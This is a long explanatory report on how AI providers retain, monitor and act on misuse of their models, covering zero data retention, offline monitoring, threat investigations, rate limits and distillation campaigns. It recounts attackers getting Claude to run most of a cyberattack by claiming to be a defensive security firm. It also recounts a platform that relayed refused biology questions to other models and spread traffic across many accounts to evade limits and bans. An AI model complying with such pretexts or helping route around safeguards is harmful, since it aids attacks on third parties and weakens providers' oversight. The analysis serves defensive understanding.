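Anthropic's new rule covered its Mythos-class models, including Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and any later models the company judged similarly capable. From 9 June 2026, it required 30-day storage of prompts and answers on every platform that offered these models. Nothing changed for consumers, since Anthropic already stored their conversations for safety purposes. Organisations with zero data retention had to switch storage on or do without the new models.

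A customer using Anthropic's own platform could limit the effect by allowing storage in one workspace and keeping zero data retention in the others. According to Anthropic's *Covered models*, eligible customers could also continue to use earlier Claude models under their existing terms. Under the same policy, the storage period is "at least 30 days".

Anthropic's employees could open a stored conversation only if its systems had flagged it for potential serious harm or if the customer asked in writing. A small group of approved reviewers did this with tools that prevented copying and downloading, and every viewing left an entry in a log that the reviewers could not change. Anthropic automatically deleted the text after 30 days, unless it was part of a safety investigation or the law required Anthropic to keep it. An earlier version of the page allowed Anthropic to keep anything that its automated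 systems had flagged, so a false alarm could have extended the storage without any human decision.

Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular. In an August risk report, quoted by Axios, it wrote that the policy would "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)", but it called the storage essential for detecting sophisticated attacks that span several requests. Companies rarely choose to make their best product harder to sell, so the decision is some evidence that Anthropic believed its argument, though it doesn't show that the argument was right.

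Customers objected to data retention. Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, reported pushback on social media, and according to TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic*, Microsoft limited its employees' use of Fable 5 over data retention concerns. Many regulated businesses accepted the security argument but could not use the models because their own rules or contracts did not allow it.

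Anthropic also needed to justify the 30-day period better. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that the company argued for keeping data for "a meaningful period of time" without explaining why this should be 30 days. Thirty days of text would cover the three-week break-in above, but if a thief waited six weeks between steps, the text from each step would be gone before the next.

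### OpenAI's answer in August

On 19 August OpenAI said it would continue to offer zero data retention for its most advanced models. It accepted that some serious risks become visible only across several interactions, and previewed a system called Private Safety Processing, meant to find these risks without letting OpenAI staff read the text.

In this system, the text stays on infrastructure that the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers under encryption keys that the customer holds. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions. When they find one, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI sees only its category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. A customer who disagrees can appeal and choose whether to send OpenAI the relevant text.

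A law firm that OpenAI has wrongly flagged might have to choose between revealing a client's papers to clear its name and accepting the penalty. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted that OpenAI had given few details about how it would handle false positives.

OpenAI also announced Private Safety Processing early, while it was still testing the system with a few customers. Most zero-retention traffic was therefore covered only by checks on individual interactions, which both OpenAI and Anthropic considered insufficient for some serious risks. Anthropic had closed this gap in June with a measure that was more intrusive for its customers, while OpenAI left it open until it could build a less intrusive one. The rollout began in September, according to iXBT's *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026).

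Anthropic was working on something similar. The day after OpenAI's post, Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, wrote on X that the company would let customers keep the data on their own infrastructure. He also said Anthropic had been designing the system with more than 100 customers, according to The Stack's *New Anthropic safety system will let customers keep control of data*. The work must have started before OpenAI's post, though competition may have influenced when Anthropic talked about it.

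On 1 September Anthropic announced the system as Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. To smooth the transition, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* also promised eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until the new system was ready. This is hard to reconcile with the August risk report, because Anthropic had called storage essential and weeks later agreed to do without it for some of its largest customers. It may have judged that established companies were unlikely to misuse the models. But Anthropic had seen misuse through stolen company credentials, and a thief who stole a bank's key during those months would have been covered by the bank's zero-retention terms.

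### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic opened Enterprise Frontier Safeguards to eligible customers as a public beta on 23 November. Metz explains that the 30-day requirement for Mythos and Fable remains, but a business can now meet it with its own cloud storage.

Suppose a bank employee sends Claude a prompt. Claude answers as usual, and the system writes an encrypted record to the bank's own cloud account. Abdullahi's *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* reports that the system then promptly deletes its temporary copies. The record may include the prompt, the answer and the model's reasoning. The bank holds the encryption keys and sets the access rules. However, Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports that even the bank's staff cannot read the records directly, because they are in a protected format.

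The cloud company then runs Anthropic's software to examine the records. Jon Turow, Anthropic's head of safeguards for its most advanced models, told Metz that the software does occasional 15-minute scans. It looks for serious misuse across many requests, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and for signs of stolen credentials. It also looks for AI agents that go beyond what their users intended.

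When the software finds something suspicious, it creates a report called a Safety Case. According to Abdullahi, the report contains the category of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts. The bank's security team reviews those transcripts, decides what to do and reports back. Anthropic also receives an alert but cannot open the transcripts.

This restores most of what zero data retention lost in the three-week break-in, because software can again compare the first request with the fifth. It may work better than review by Anthropic when a key is stolen, because the alert goes to the victim, who knows whether it hired a contractor that weekend and has a strong reason to cancel the key.

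Sending alerts to the customer works less well when the customer is deliberately misusing the model, because the alert reveals that the misuse has been detected. An insider who handles the company's alerts could ignore one about himself. Anthropic would still know that an alert existed, but it would have to decide whether to suspend the account without reading any prompts. Help Net Security observes that the job of reading alerts now falls to the customer's security team. Even at an honest company, a small team may leave a serious alert unread over a weekend.

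When customers choose the fully automated option, Anthropic also loses a way to learn from its mistakes. Anthropic says that human review of flags adds value by confirming real misuse and clearing false positives. Its own reviewers can no longer do this for these customers, so Anthropic depends on what the customers report. If the software misses an attack, there is no alert, and nobody at Anthropic can search the old text for it later.

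On Anthropic's own platform, the coverage applies to ordinary Messages API requests but does not automatically extend to uploaded files, batch results or managed agent sessions, according to Exame. Anthropic has promised monitoring "across time and accounts" but did not say in its announcement whether the software can compare records held by different companies. If it cannot, someone with stolen keys from five banks could spread an attack across all five, leaving each bank with a record of only part of it. Help Net Security noted in September that Anthropic had not disclosed how much past traffic the software examines at a time.

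Neither the June rule nor the September announcement gives the number of attacks that 30-day storage exposed but single-request checks missed. Without that number, outsiders can't judge how much protection Anthropic gained in June or how much of it remains under the new system.

### OpenAI's private inference test

Zero data retention and Enterprise Frontier Safeguards both govern what happens to text after the model has answered. While the model is working, the provider's computer normally has to hold the prompt in readable form, so an employee or intruder with enough control over that computer could copy it.

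OpenAI is testing a way to prevent this, called Private Inference. On 25 November Sam Altman announced that a small group of business customers had begun trying it. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) describes a system that processes prompts and answers inside isolated hardware, so that in theory not even OpenAI's engineers can read them. In this general technique, known as confidential computing, the hardware separates part of its memory from the rest of the machine and issues an attestation, a signed statement of which program is running there. The customer's software can check this statement before sending anything.

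Private Inference does not determine who stores the text for later safety checks, so OpenAI combines it with Private Safety Processing. In the combined setup, the customer holds the keys, automated systems scan the text, and OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert. The table compares the arrangements.

| Arrangement | Where the text is after the answer | Can the provider's staff read it? | Can software find patterns over weeks? |
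|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day rule | With Anthropic or a cloud partner | Approved reviewers, if flagged or if the customer asks | Yes |
| Zero data retention alone | The provider keeps no copy | Not after processing, apart from exceptions | No |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | In the customer's cloud account | No | Yes |
| Private Safety Processing | With the customer, or with OpenAI under the customer's keys | No | Yes, by design |
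| Private Inference with Private Safety Processing | As in the row above | No, including while the model runs | Yes, by design |

The last row depends on the hardware working as its maker claims. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, warns that such systems do not give the same guarantee as end-to-end encryption, in which only the sender and recipient can read a message. Users still have to trust the hardware manufacturer, outside network operators and the systems that monitor for abuse.

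Outsiders also need enough information to check the claims. *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper on confidential AI servers, says that Google's version is hard to verify because its code is closed, and that Anthropic had published only a high-level overview of its own approach. It calls Apple's Private Cloud Compute the most advanced design in use. OpenAI had not disclosed the technical details of Private Inference when the test began, according to *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. For now, customers outside the test have to trust OpenAI's description.

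In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Sai Deep Tetali, an engineer at OpenAI, argues that encryption and attestation can improve both privacy and safety. This is plausible for misuse that software already recognises, since a classifier can run inside isolated hardware as well as outside it. It is less convincing for new kinds of misuse, which somebody has to discover before anyone can train a classifier to find them. If nobody at the provider can read the traffic, the provider depends more on customers, victims and outside researchers to discover them.

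### Reviewers, thieves and courts

The first privacy objection to logging concerns the provider's own staff. Anthropic set strict limits on reviewers under the June rule, but a log of who opened a conversation mainly helps after someone has misused their access. Customers also had to trust that the controls worked as described. Anthropic offered eligible organisations their own encryption keys and audit logs, which reduced the need for trust but did not remove it.

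A second concern is theft, since stored prompts from banks, hospitals and law firms would be valuable to spies and blackmailers. Keeping no prompts would remove this risk. Deleting them after 30 days limits the damage, because a thief who copied the store once would get about a month of each customer's text, plus anything held longer for an investigation. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards divides the store among the customers' cloud accounts, so a single break-in exposes less, but a customer may protect its account less carefully than Anthropic would protect a central store.

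A court can override a deletion schedule. OpenAI had to produce 20 million user chats in The New York Times's copyright infringement suit against it, according to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*. Jalan, in *Private Inference vs Cloud AI*, a blog post for the AI company Prem AI, recalls that in June 2025 OpenAI told customers a court order had made it preserve data they presumed deleted. The dispute affected how long users' conversations were kept and who might see them, even though those users had no part in it. Anthropic's 30-day rule also has an exception for legal requirements.

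Customer-held storage helps here because a court order is less useful against a provider that has no readable copy, and the customer can argue its own case if someone demands the records. But the records still exist for 30 days, and a court could order the customer to preserve them. Under the older form of zero data retention, monitoring did not require anyone to keep a copy. A business that wanted as few records as possible is therefore worse off under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, even though Anthropic describes it as having the privacy of zero data retention.

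Lawyers and doctors face a different problem, because they may break a duty of secrecy merely by letting the wrong person see a document. JetStream Security's *AI Advisory* warned that Anthropic's protections under the June rule were not equivalent to zero retention, and called the difference critical for anyone bound by attorney-client privilege, financial confidentiality or HIPAA, the US law on medical privacy. Banks and other businesses told Anthropic that trusting another company with their data meant notifying all their customers and rewriting contracts. They accepted that someone should review suspicious activity, but many wanted the reviewer to be one of their own employees, who already had permission to see the material.

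Defenders of logging can reply that deleting requests may harm people other than the customer's clients. If a thief uses a law firm's key to attack a hospital supplier, patients who never agreed to the firm's privacy terms may suffer because nobody kept the text that would have revealed the plan. This is a strong argument for letting software compare requests over time, but a weaker one for letting the provider's employees read them, since the newer systems are meant to compare requests without human readers. It is unknown how much safety is lost when employees can't read the requests.

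The new choices are mainly for businesses. Pragya points out in *Anthropic data retention policy changed* that the June rule still applies to non-enterprise customers who use Mythos-class models. OpenAI doesn't offer zero data retention on its consumer plans. A lawyer who works alone owes her clients the same secrecy as a large firm does, but if she uses a consumer plan, the provider keeps her prompts and she can't move them to her own storage.

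## Finding misuse in logged requests

A filter has to check a request while the customer waits for an answer. A provider that keeps the request can review it a day or a week later, alongside everything else the account has sent. This review, known as offline monitoring, comes too late to block an answer, but it can show what the account has been doing as a whole and give the provider grounds to stop it.

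The thief in the three-week break-in would still be hard to find, since he sent only five requests among thousands from the firm's own staff.

### From a flag to a ban

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how the company's investigators detect suspicious activity, investigate it, attribute it to someone where the evidence allows, ban the accounts, use the findings to improve the safeguards, and share some of what they learn. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes several dozen cases in enough detail for readers to follow these steps.

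Software does much of the detecting, and it can use habits as well as content to identify misuse. One person in Bangladesh ran a fake-news operation through 29 Claude accounts, switching between them to avoid limits and detection. The person's program always asked for a batch of 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 descriptions of images. Such a pattern can link accounts even if they have different names and email addresses and nothing else in common. Anthropic expected the person to return, so it built detections around the operation's habits.

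After activity is flagged, an investigator has to work out its purpose. In April 2026 a Chinese app studio was using Claude to build and run more than 20 dating apps that promised human matches. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 invented personas talked to at least 25,000 people. The instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary roleplay product. Anthropic found that neither the deception nor the money was visible in any single exchange, so even a perfect filter on individual messages could have missed the fraud.

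Logged text can also reveal who users are without an identity check. Employees of three Iranian propaganda bodies used foreign phone numbers and virtual private networks (VPNs), which disguise a user's location, to conceal who they were, but they repeatedly named their institutions and roles in their conversations with Claude.

The first lead can come from several places, as these examples from the September report show.

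| What started the investigation | What Anthropic found |
|---|---|
| A tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group | A Russian-speaking user producing daily propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic |
| A tip from OpenAI about somebody who had returned to its platform after a ban | One person writing Kenyan political tweets in batches of 50 |
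| A request that a classifier had blocked | A covert platform serving dozens of life scientists |
| Ongoing investigations into influence operations in a region | A French advertising agency behind about 70 fake news sites |
| A sweep of 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions | About 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science |

Two of these five leads came from outside the company. The sweep had a different weakness. Because it started from who the users were, most of what it found was legitimate work that someone had to examine and set aside.

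### Clio: reading conversations in bulk

Investigators cannot read millions of conversations, and customers would object if they tried. In December 2024 Anthropic described a system called Clio that let its staff see what people were using Claude for without reading individual chats. It worked in four steps:

1. A model read each conversation and wrote a short description of what the user wanted, leaving out names and other private details.
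2. Software converted the descriptions into lists of numbers, so that similar descriptions had similar numbers, and sorted them into groups.
3. A model gave each group a title and a summary. Clio discarded groups that came from too few users, because a summary of three people's chats might identify them.
4. A model checked the summaries for private details that had slipped through. Clio arranged the groups in a hierarchy, so an analyst could start with a broad topic and move down to narrower ones.

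Clio helped Anthropic find a network of automated accounts that were producing spam for search engines. Each conversation looked acceptable on its own, and the abuse became apparent only when many similar ones appeared together.

This method works best when many accounts do the same thing. The privacy rule in step 3 also hides a lone attacker, because one thief's five requests are far too few to appear as a group. If Clio sorted them by topic, it would probably group them with requests from thousands of system administrators.

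Anthropic's current description of its threat work does not mention Clio, so it is unclear how much investigators still rely on it. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes a process that works account by account. Automated safeguards and human investigators identify the accounts, then Anthropic summarizes what each one did and extracts the attack techniques from the summary. This process suits rare and serious misuse better than Clio does, but it gives up some of Clio's privacy because it aims to identify accounts. Privacy then depends on the rules about who may open a flagged conversation or, for some businesses, on scanning software that keeps the text in the customer's own cloud.

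### What OpenAI had learned by 2022

Less than two years after launching the GPT-3 API, OpenAI reported in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) that it had detected and stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse the model, for a much wider range of purposes than the disinformation it had prepared for.

OpenAI built its rules and detection around the dangers that researchers had predicted, mainly misleading political content from GPT-3 and malicious software from Codex, its model for writing code. It then found people using GPT-3 to write spam for dubious medical products and to roleplay racist fantasies. It had not anticipated some of this misuse, and had expected other kinds to be much rarer. OpenAI admitted that it was slower to act where it had no clear policy.

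The logs also let OpenAI test its cap on the length of GPT-3's answers. It had set the cap because people running earlier influence operations had written long misleading articles by hand. A pilot study then found that such caps had little effect on policy violations. OpenAI came to think that short posts, which make misleading content look popular, could be the greater risk.

Testing before release could hardly have produced these findings. A tester can ask a model for a fake news story and grade the result, but someone has to think of each test first, and nobody had given much thought to medical spam. Even a good test of what the model can do doesn't measure how many people will want to use it that way. OpenAI also found that existing academic test sets often failed to reflect the misuse it saw in practice.

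The forecasts were incomplete rather than wrong. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) reported that the company had closed accounts linked to these operations, but said its services had not significantly increased the operations' audiences. There is also a limit to how much a company should rely on logs to learn about misuse, because they record it only after someone has tried it. Waiting for an attempt may be tolerable for spam but not for a pathogen. Anthropic restricted biology questions on its recent models before it had firm evidence that the models could help make a weapon, which seems right when the harm would be irreversible.

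OpenAI did not break down the "hundreds of actors" by type or say how many returned. It ended by asking what kinds of incidents it might still be missing.

### Five state-linked groups, February 2024

OpenAI had publicly named the hacking groups a month before it cited them in its March 2024 comment to the US government. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) listed five: Charcoal Typhoon and Salmon Typhoon, linked to China; Crimson Sandstorm, linked to Iran; Emerald Sleet, linked to North Korea; and Forest Blizzard, linked to Russia.

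OpenAI found the hacking groups by sharing information with Microsoft. The groups' names follow Microsoft's labelling system, so what Microsoft knew about them from other sources probably helped more than anything in their prompts. The groups mostly used OpenAI's services to look up public information, translate text, find coding errors and run basic coding tasks. Charcoal Typhoon, for instance, researched companies and cybersecurity tools. These requests mattered because of who sent them. Millions of people make similar requests, so a classifier that flagged them all would be useless.

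The harm before detection seems to have been small. OpenAI concluded that its models offered "only limited, incremental capabilities for malicious cybersecurity tasks". SecureWorld (2024) reported that both companies thought AI systems added only limited capabilities compared with existing tools, though they expected the threat to grow.

OpenAI closed the accounts. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft, OpenAI release new research on state-backed hackers’ use of AI models* (2024) notes that the companies also published principles for dealing with such groups, including blocking their accounts. If the models added so little, losing access can't have set the groups back much. The investigation was more useful for giving the public specific examples of what state hackers were asking AI models to do.

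### GTG-1002, September 2025

Nineteen months later, a hacking group was using a model to carry out most of an attack. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the company detected suspicious activity in mid-September and attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002.

The law firm Paul, Weiss summarised Anthropic's findings in *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*. The attackers told Claude they were a cybersecurity firm doing defensive testing, and Claude then carried out 80 to 90% of the operation by itself. It tried to break into about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

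This time the campaign harmed real victims before Anthropic stopped it. According to Guru and colleagues, GTG-1002 compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack* reports that Anthropic banned the accounts, notified the affected organisations, passed its findings to governments and other companies, and added classifiers. Hosting the model probably made it easier to warn the victims, because Claude was executing the commands itself and its requests and answers would have contained much of the attack.

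GTG-1002 also shows that the number of attack techniques an account uses can be a misleading measure of risk. Guru and colleagues counted 30 techniques in the campaign, compared with 16 for the typical banned account in their study. But dozens of medium-risk users came close to 30 and several low-risk users exceeded it, so ranking accounts by this number would not have put GTG-1002 at the top. GTG-1002 differed because the attackers had built software around Claude that linked the stages of the attack, which let Claude move from one to the next and decide what to do with little human help. Anthropic says it is now developing signals to detect this kind of behaviour.

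### A research platform that came back

In May 2026 one of Anthropic's biological safety classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would alter the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, in ways that could help it spread and evade immunity. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but the work would take place at a military research institute.

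The classifier had blocked every exchange connected with the application. Anthropic investigated anyway, because of the combination of subject and institution, and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic offers no service. The platform sent its traffic through a service with zero data retention, which hid the content of the requests. But for their own work, the platform's developers used Claude through other accounts outside that arrangement, and in those conversations they described the scientists as customers who were sensitive to being blocked. They had also built a way to send a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse.

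The harm in this case is difficult to judge. Such research can help develop vaccines, and Anthropic does not claim that the scientists meant to hurt anyone, so it withheld the names of the country and the institutions. Nothing in its account suggests that anyone released a virus.

Anthropic banned the associated accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and informed governments and the other AI companies concerned. The operator returned within days. Within weeks, the developers were using consumer subscriptions under new identities, and the scientists were still reaching Claude through zero-retention partners. Claude wrote much of the code that diverted biology questions to more permissive models, because the developers presented the task as a fix for excessive refusals. Claude also gave editorial help with the chikungunya research, which was past the proposal stage.

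In this case the filter worked as intended and the investigation uncovered far more than the filter could have, but neither stopped the platform for long. Anthropic did learn from continued monitoring that the research was under way, and that the operators were now sending the riskiest questions to models it could not monitor.

Providers sometimes ban an account too late to stop the misuse. A consultant in Mali, probably working with the country's intelligence service, used one Claude subscription to build a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards, including software that could produce a dossier on any phone number without requiring a warrant. By the time Anthropic closed the account, the platform was running on local computers with a local model. Anthropic acknowledged that its ban disrupted the consultant's programming but not the platform's deployment.

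### 832 banned accounts

Individual cases show what monitoring can find, but not how common such misuse is. The largest published set of cases comes from Guru and colleagues, who studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They sorted the activity using ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods run by the non-profit MITRE, and recorded 13,873 observations.

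Most of the accounts used Claude to prepare attacks. About 560 of them, roughly two thirds, used it to help write malicious software. Only 54 used it to spread from one computer to others inside a network (lateral movement).

The study also scores each account's risk from 0 to 100 by adding points for how threatening the user is, how much the model contributed, and how much damage resulted or could have resulted. The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Anthropic added the points rather than multiplying them so that a missing factor would not reduce the score to zero. Someone who builds working malware but has no known victim still gets a high score, so the score is useful for deciding whom to investigate but not for measuring harm done.

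The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from about 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is helping attackers do more dangerous work, but they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. The risk score draws partly on Anthropic's own safety classifiers, so if those classifiers became better at recognising the later stages of an attack, more accounts would score highly even if attackers' behaviour had not changed.

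These 832 accounts are also not a random sample of those Anthropic banned that year, because it chose accounts whose activities it knew in enough detail to classify. This selection probably favours busy accounts over people who asked two or three harmful questions and left. The study states that the number of attackers using AI is growing, but a percentage within a selected group of banned accounts cannot establish that.

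The September report has a different selection problem. It covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and the company says these are the most notable and novel cases rather than typical misuse. Readers therefore can't use the report to tell whether fraud is more common than espionage.

Only one of the cases involved Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and the Mythos class, and in that case someone was copying a model's abilities. The safeguards on those models may be the reason, as Anthropic says, but the general public has no access to Mythos, and Fable had been available for only about three months when the period ended. The monitoring may also have missed some cases.

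### The missing detection rate

A provider's detection rate is the number of misusers it caught divided by the total number, including those it missed. The published reports give only the number caught. The 832 accounts in Anthropic's study would be 83% of the total if its monitoring had missed 168 others like them, but 1% if it had missed 82,368, and the study would look the same either way.

A rise in the number of bans is not a reliable sign of growing misuse, because it could mean more attackers, better detection, or the same attackers opening more accounts. The Bangladeshi operation, for example, was one person with 29 accounts, so it would add 29 to a count of banned accounts.

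A provider could estimate the share of misuse it catches in at least two ways. It could pay testers to run realistic misuse campaigns under false names, without telling the monitoring team, and see how many the team finds. This would show how well monitoring works against the tricks the testers know. It could also compare the misusers its own systems flag with an independent list of those reported by outsiders. If outsiders report 50 misusers and the systems have already flagged 10 of them, that suggests the systems catch about one in five. This estimate would be biased if outsiders mostly notice people who post in public, but it would be much better than nothing. Anthropic names a few cases that began with a tip, but doesn't say how many of the people reported to it were already under investigation.

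Monitoring sometimes misses misuse, at least for a while. Criminals used one stolen Claude key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, and a French-speaking activist who targeted political parties worked for a month entirely on stolen keys. Anthropic learned of the radio propaganda in the Central African Republic from outside investigators. In a case involving Chinese police surveillance, Claude complied with the requests over many sessions without being stopped.

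Outside evidence also supports some of the reports. In July 2026, Microsoft published its own account of a hacking method that Anthropic had seen a Russian espionage group use against hotel guests. The journalism network Forbidden Stories had described a surveillance product made by a company called S2T three years before Anthropic banned an account it linked to the firm. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) covers a scam in which fake lawyers offered to recover money for victims of earlier scams, and the FBI issued a public warning about the same scheme. This evidence is good reason to believe the cases are real, but it does not help estimate the rate, since only known cases can be confirmed.

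The damage is often uncertain even in known cases, because the provider sees what users type but not what happens afterwards. In another scam, run from Cambodia against Indonesian men, the scammers' prompts suggested that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not verify either claim, and scammers have reasons to exaggerate to their bosses.

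Catching a user also doesn't necessarily prevent what they planned. A user connected with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against the Japanese prime minister, and it refused. The user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's model. The reports described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on local machines. OpenAI learned a lot about the operation and banned the account, but there is little sign that this slowed the operation.

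### Telling victims, other companies and governments

A provider usually sees only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes users, apparently in China, who seem to have used or tried to use models from OpenAI and another American company. The dating-app studio gave different jobs to different companies' models. If only one company bans the users, they can move the work to another company's models.

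Companies therefore pass on what they find. OpenAI's tip about the Kenyan tweets led Anthropic to an account it might otherwise have missed, and Anthropic told Apple and Google how the dating apps had evaded their reviews. Both AI companies also publish threat reports, which often list the web addresses and account names an operation used so that other companies can search their own records. OpenAI has published these reports since 2024, and Anthropic issued three in 2025 before the long one in September 2026.

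Victims can benefit most from a quick warning, because they can change passwords and shut intruders out. Anthropic contacted victims in the GTG-1002 case and after it banned accounts linked to ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment not to publish it.

Telling governments about misuse is harder. Anthropic reported an Iranian user who was compiling material for targeting American warships, and it told governments about the chikungunya platform. Anthropic says it shares intelligence with authorities "where appropriate" in its general description of the practice, and "when relevant" on its threat intelligence page. The company decides what those words mean in each case. Users can't tell from either phrase how serious a threat has to be, or how certain Anthropic has to be about it, before the company reports a conversation to the police.

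A low threshold for reporting users to the authorities would expose many innocent people. Most of the roughly 35 research efforts in Anthropic's 30-day sweep were ordinary science, and a scientist whose name reaches a security service may find it very hard to clear. If the threshold is high, a provider could fail to report evidence of a plan that the police could have stopped. Anthropic says that obvious plans to cause harm with biology would be easy to block and report, but that skilled people rarely make their plans obvious.

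It also matters which government receives the report. The Malian consultant was probably building his platform for the state, so a report to the Malian authorities would have gone to his customer. Several of the Chinese and Iranian users worked for security services. In such cases the provider has to choose another country's government to inform, and Anthropic's report does not name the governments the company informed.

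## Rate limits and traffic spread over many accounts

A rate limit applies regardless of a request's content, so it can slow misuse that no filter or investigator has recognised. But each limit covers only one account, which is partly why the fake-news operator in Bangladesh switched between 29 Claude accounts.

### The arithmetic of a limit

Many servers enforce rate limits with a token bucket. Each account has a bucket that holds up to B permits. (Engineers call these permits tokens, but they are unrelated to the tokens of text that a model reads and writes.) Each request uses one permit, and the server adds r permits per minute until the bucket is full. If the bucket is empty, the server returns an error.

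An account with a full bucket starts with B permits, and over the next T minutes the server adds at most rT more. The account can therefore send at most

B + rT

requests in that time, and N accounts with a bucket each can send at most

N(B + rT).

Suppose B is 60 and r is one per minute. An account can then send 60 requests at once, and at most 1,500 in a day (60 + 1,440). The firm that summarises contracts sends about 300 requests per working day, so it would rarely notice the limit. A spammer who wants a million different emails, one per request, would need about 694 days with a single account. With 1,000 accounts, each producing 1,000 emails, he would finish in under 16 hours.

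The provider could make the limit ten times stricter, with a bucket of six permits and a new one every ten minutes. The spammer would then need about a week with his 1,000 accounts, but if he opened another 9,000, he would again need less than 16 hours. The contract firm could send at most 54 requests in an eight-hour day and would probably look for another provider. A strict limit hurts an honest customer with one account more than a spammer who can get thousands. The provider can raise the limit for customers it trusts, but then it has to know who they are.

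The same arithmetic applies when a provider counts tokens of text instead of requests. It also applies to monthly quotas, since 1,000 accounts get 1,000 quotas.

### Harms that need many answers

Rate limits matter most for misuse that needs many answers. A spammer earns very little from each email, and a propagandist needs hundreds of posts to make an opinion look popular. Volume also matters to someone who tries hundreds of variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work, and to a competitor that wants to train its own model on a hosted model's answers.

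Other kinds of misuse need only a few answers. The thief in the three-week break-in sent five requests, and a single answer could supply the missing step in a dangerous laboratory procedure. No rate limit that leaves the service usable would stop either misuse. An attack in which the model itself carries out the commands takes many requests, though perhaps no more than a busy programmer sends.

In its 2022 review of the GPT-3 API's first two years, OpenAI listed token quotas and rate limits among its ways of monitoring how people used the models. It intended the rate limits to curb spam and misleading content, and found that they also helped customers control their spending. A limit caps the bill if a program gets stuck in a loop or a thief copies the key. OpenAI gave no figure for how much spam the limits prevented.

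OpenAI found that caps on answer length had little effect on policy violations, but this is only weak evidence about rate limits, because the caps restricted the length of each answer rather than the number of requests. A person who wants a long article can ask for it in parts, and a person who wants 500 short posts never reaches the cap. A rate limit would at least slow down the person requesting 500 posts.

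### Copying a model through its answers

In 2022, Shevlane proposed quotas to limit distillation, the training of one model on another's answers. Quotas should suit this kind of misuse best. Whoever writes the prompts can choose what the second model learns. For example, a developer that wants a model to be better at programming can collect many solved programming tasks.

Distillation is often legitimate. The think tank CNAS (2026) notes that developers use it to make smaller versions of their own models, and that OpenAI and other companies offer customers tools for it. The dispute is over adversarial distillation, which OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* defines as the systematic and unauthorised use of one model's outputs or reasoning to help train, reproduce or improve another.

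In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill Claude. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges in all, with over 13 million by MiniMax, over 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and over 150,000 by DeepSeek. The companies mainly targeted Claude's ability to write code, use software tools and work through tasks with many steps.

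Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used resellers that run large networks of accounts. One network had more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the requests used for copying with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, the network replaced it with a new one. Some of the traffic reached Claude through other companies' cloud platforms, where Anthropic may see less of it.

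Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is an average of about 667 per account. Under the example limit of 60 permits and one more per minute, an account could send 667 requests in about ten hours. A single account under the same limit would have needed roughly 30 years to send all 16 million.

The number of exchanges per account varied widely. Anthropic says Moonshot used hundreds of accounts. If there were fewer than 1,000, they averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each. A strict limit might have slowed those accounts, but Moonshot could have used more accounts.

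In September, OpenAI reported a campaign with far fewer requests per account. It aimed to extract "protected reasoning", the intermediate text a model produces while working on a task, which OpenAI withholds from users. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that the activity began at a low level on 1 July and rose sharply on 24 and 25 July, when OpenAI saw 16,000 extraction requests from over 4,000 users, an average of fewer than four each. OpenAI didn't say how many of the requests succeeded.

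No usable limit could have stopped this. A limit of three requests per user over those two days would have ruined the service for OpenAI's customers, and 4,000 users could still have sent 12,000 of the 16,000 requests.

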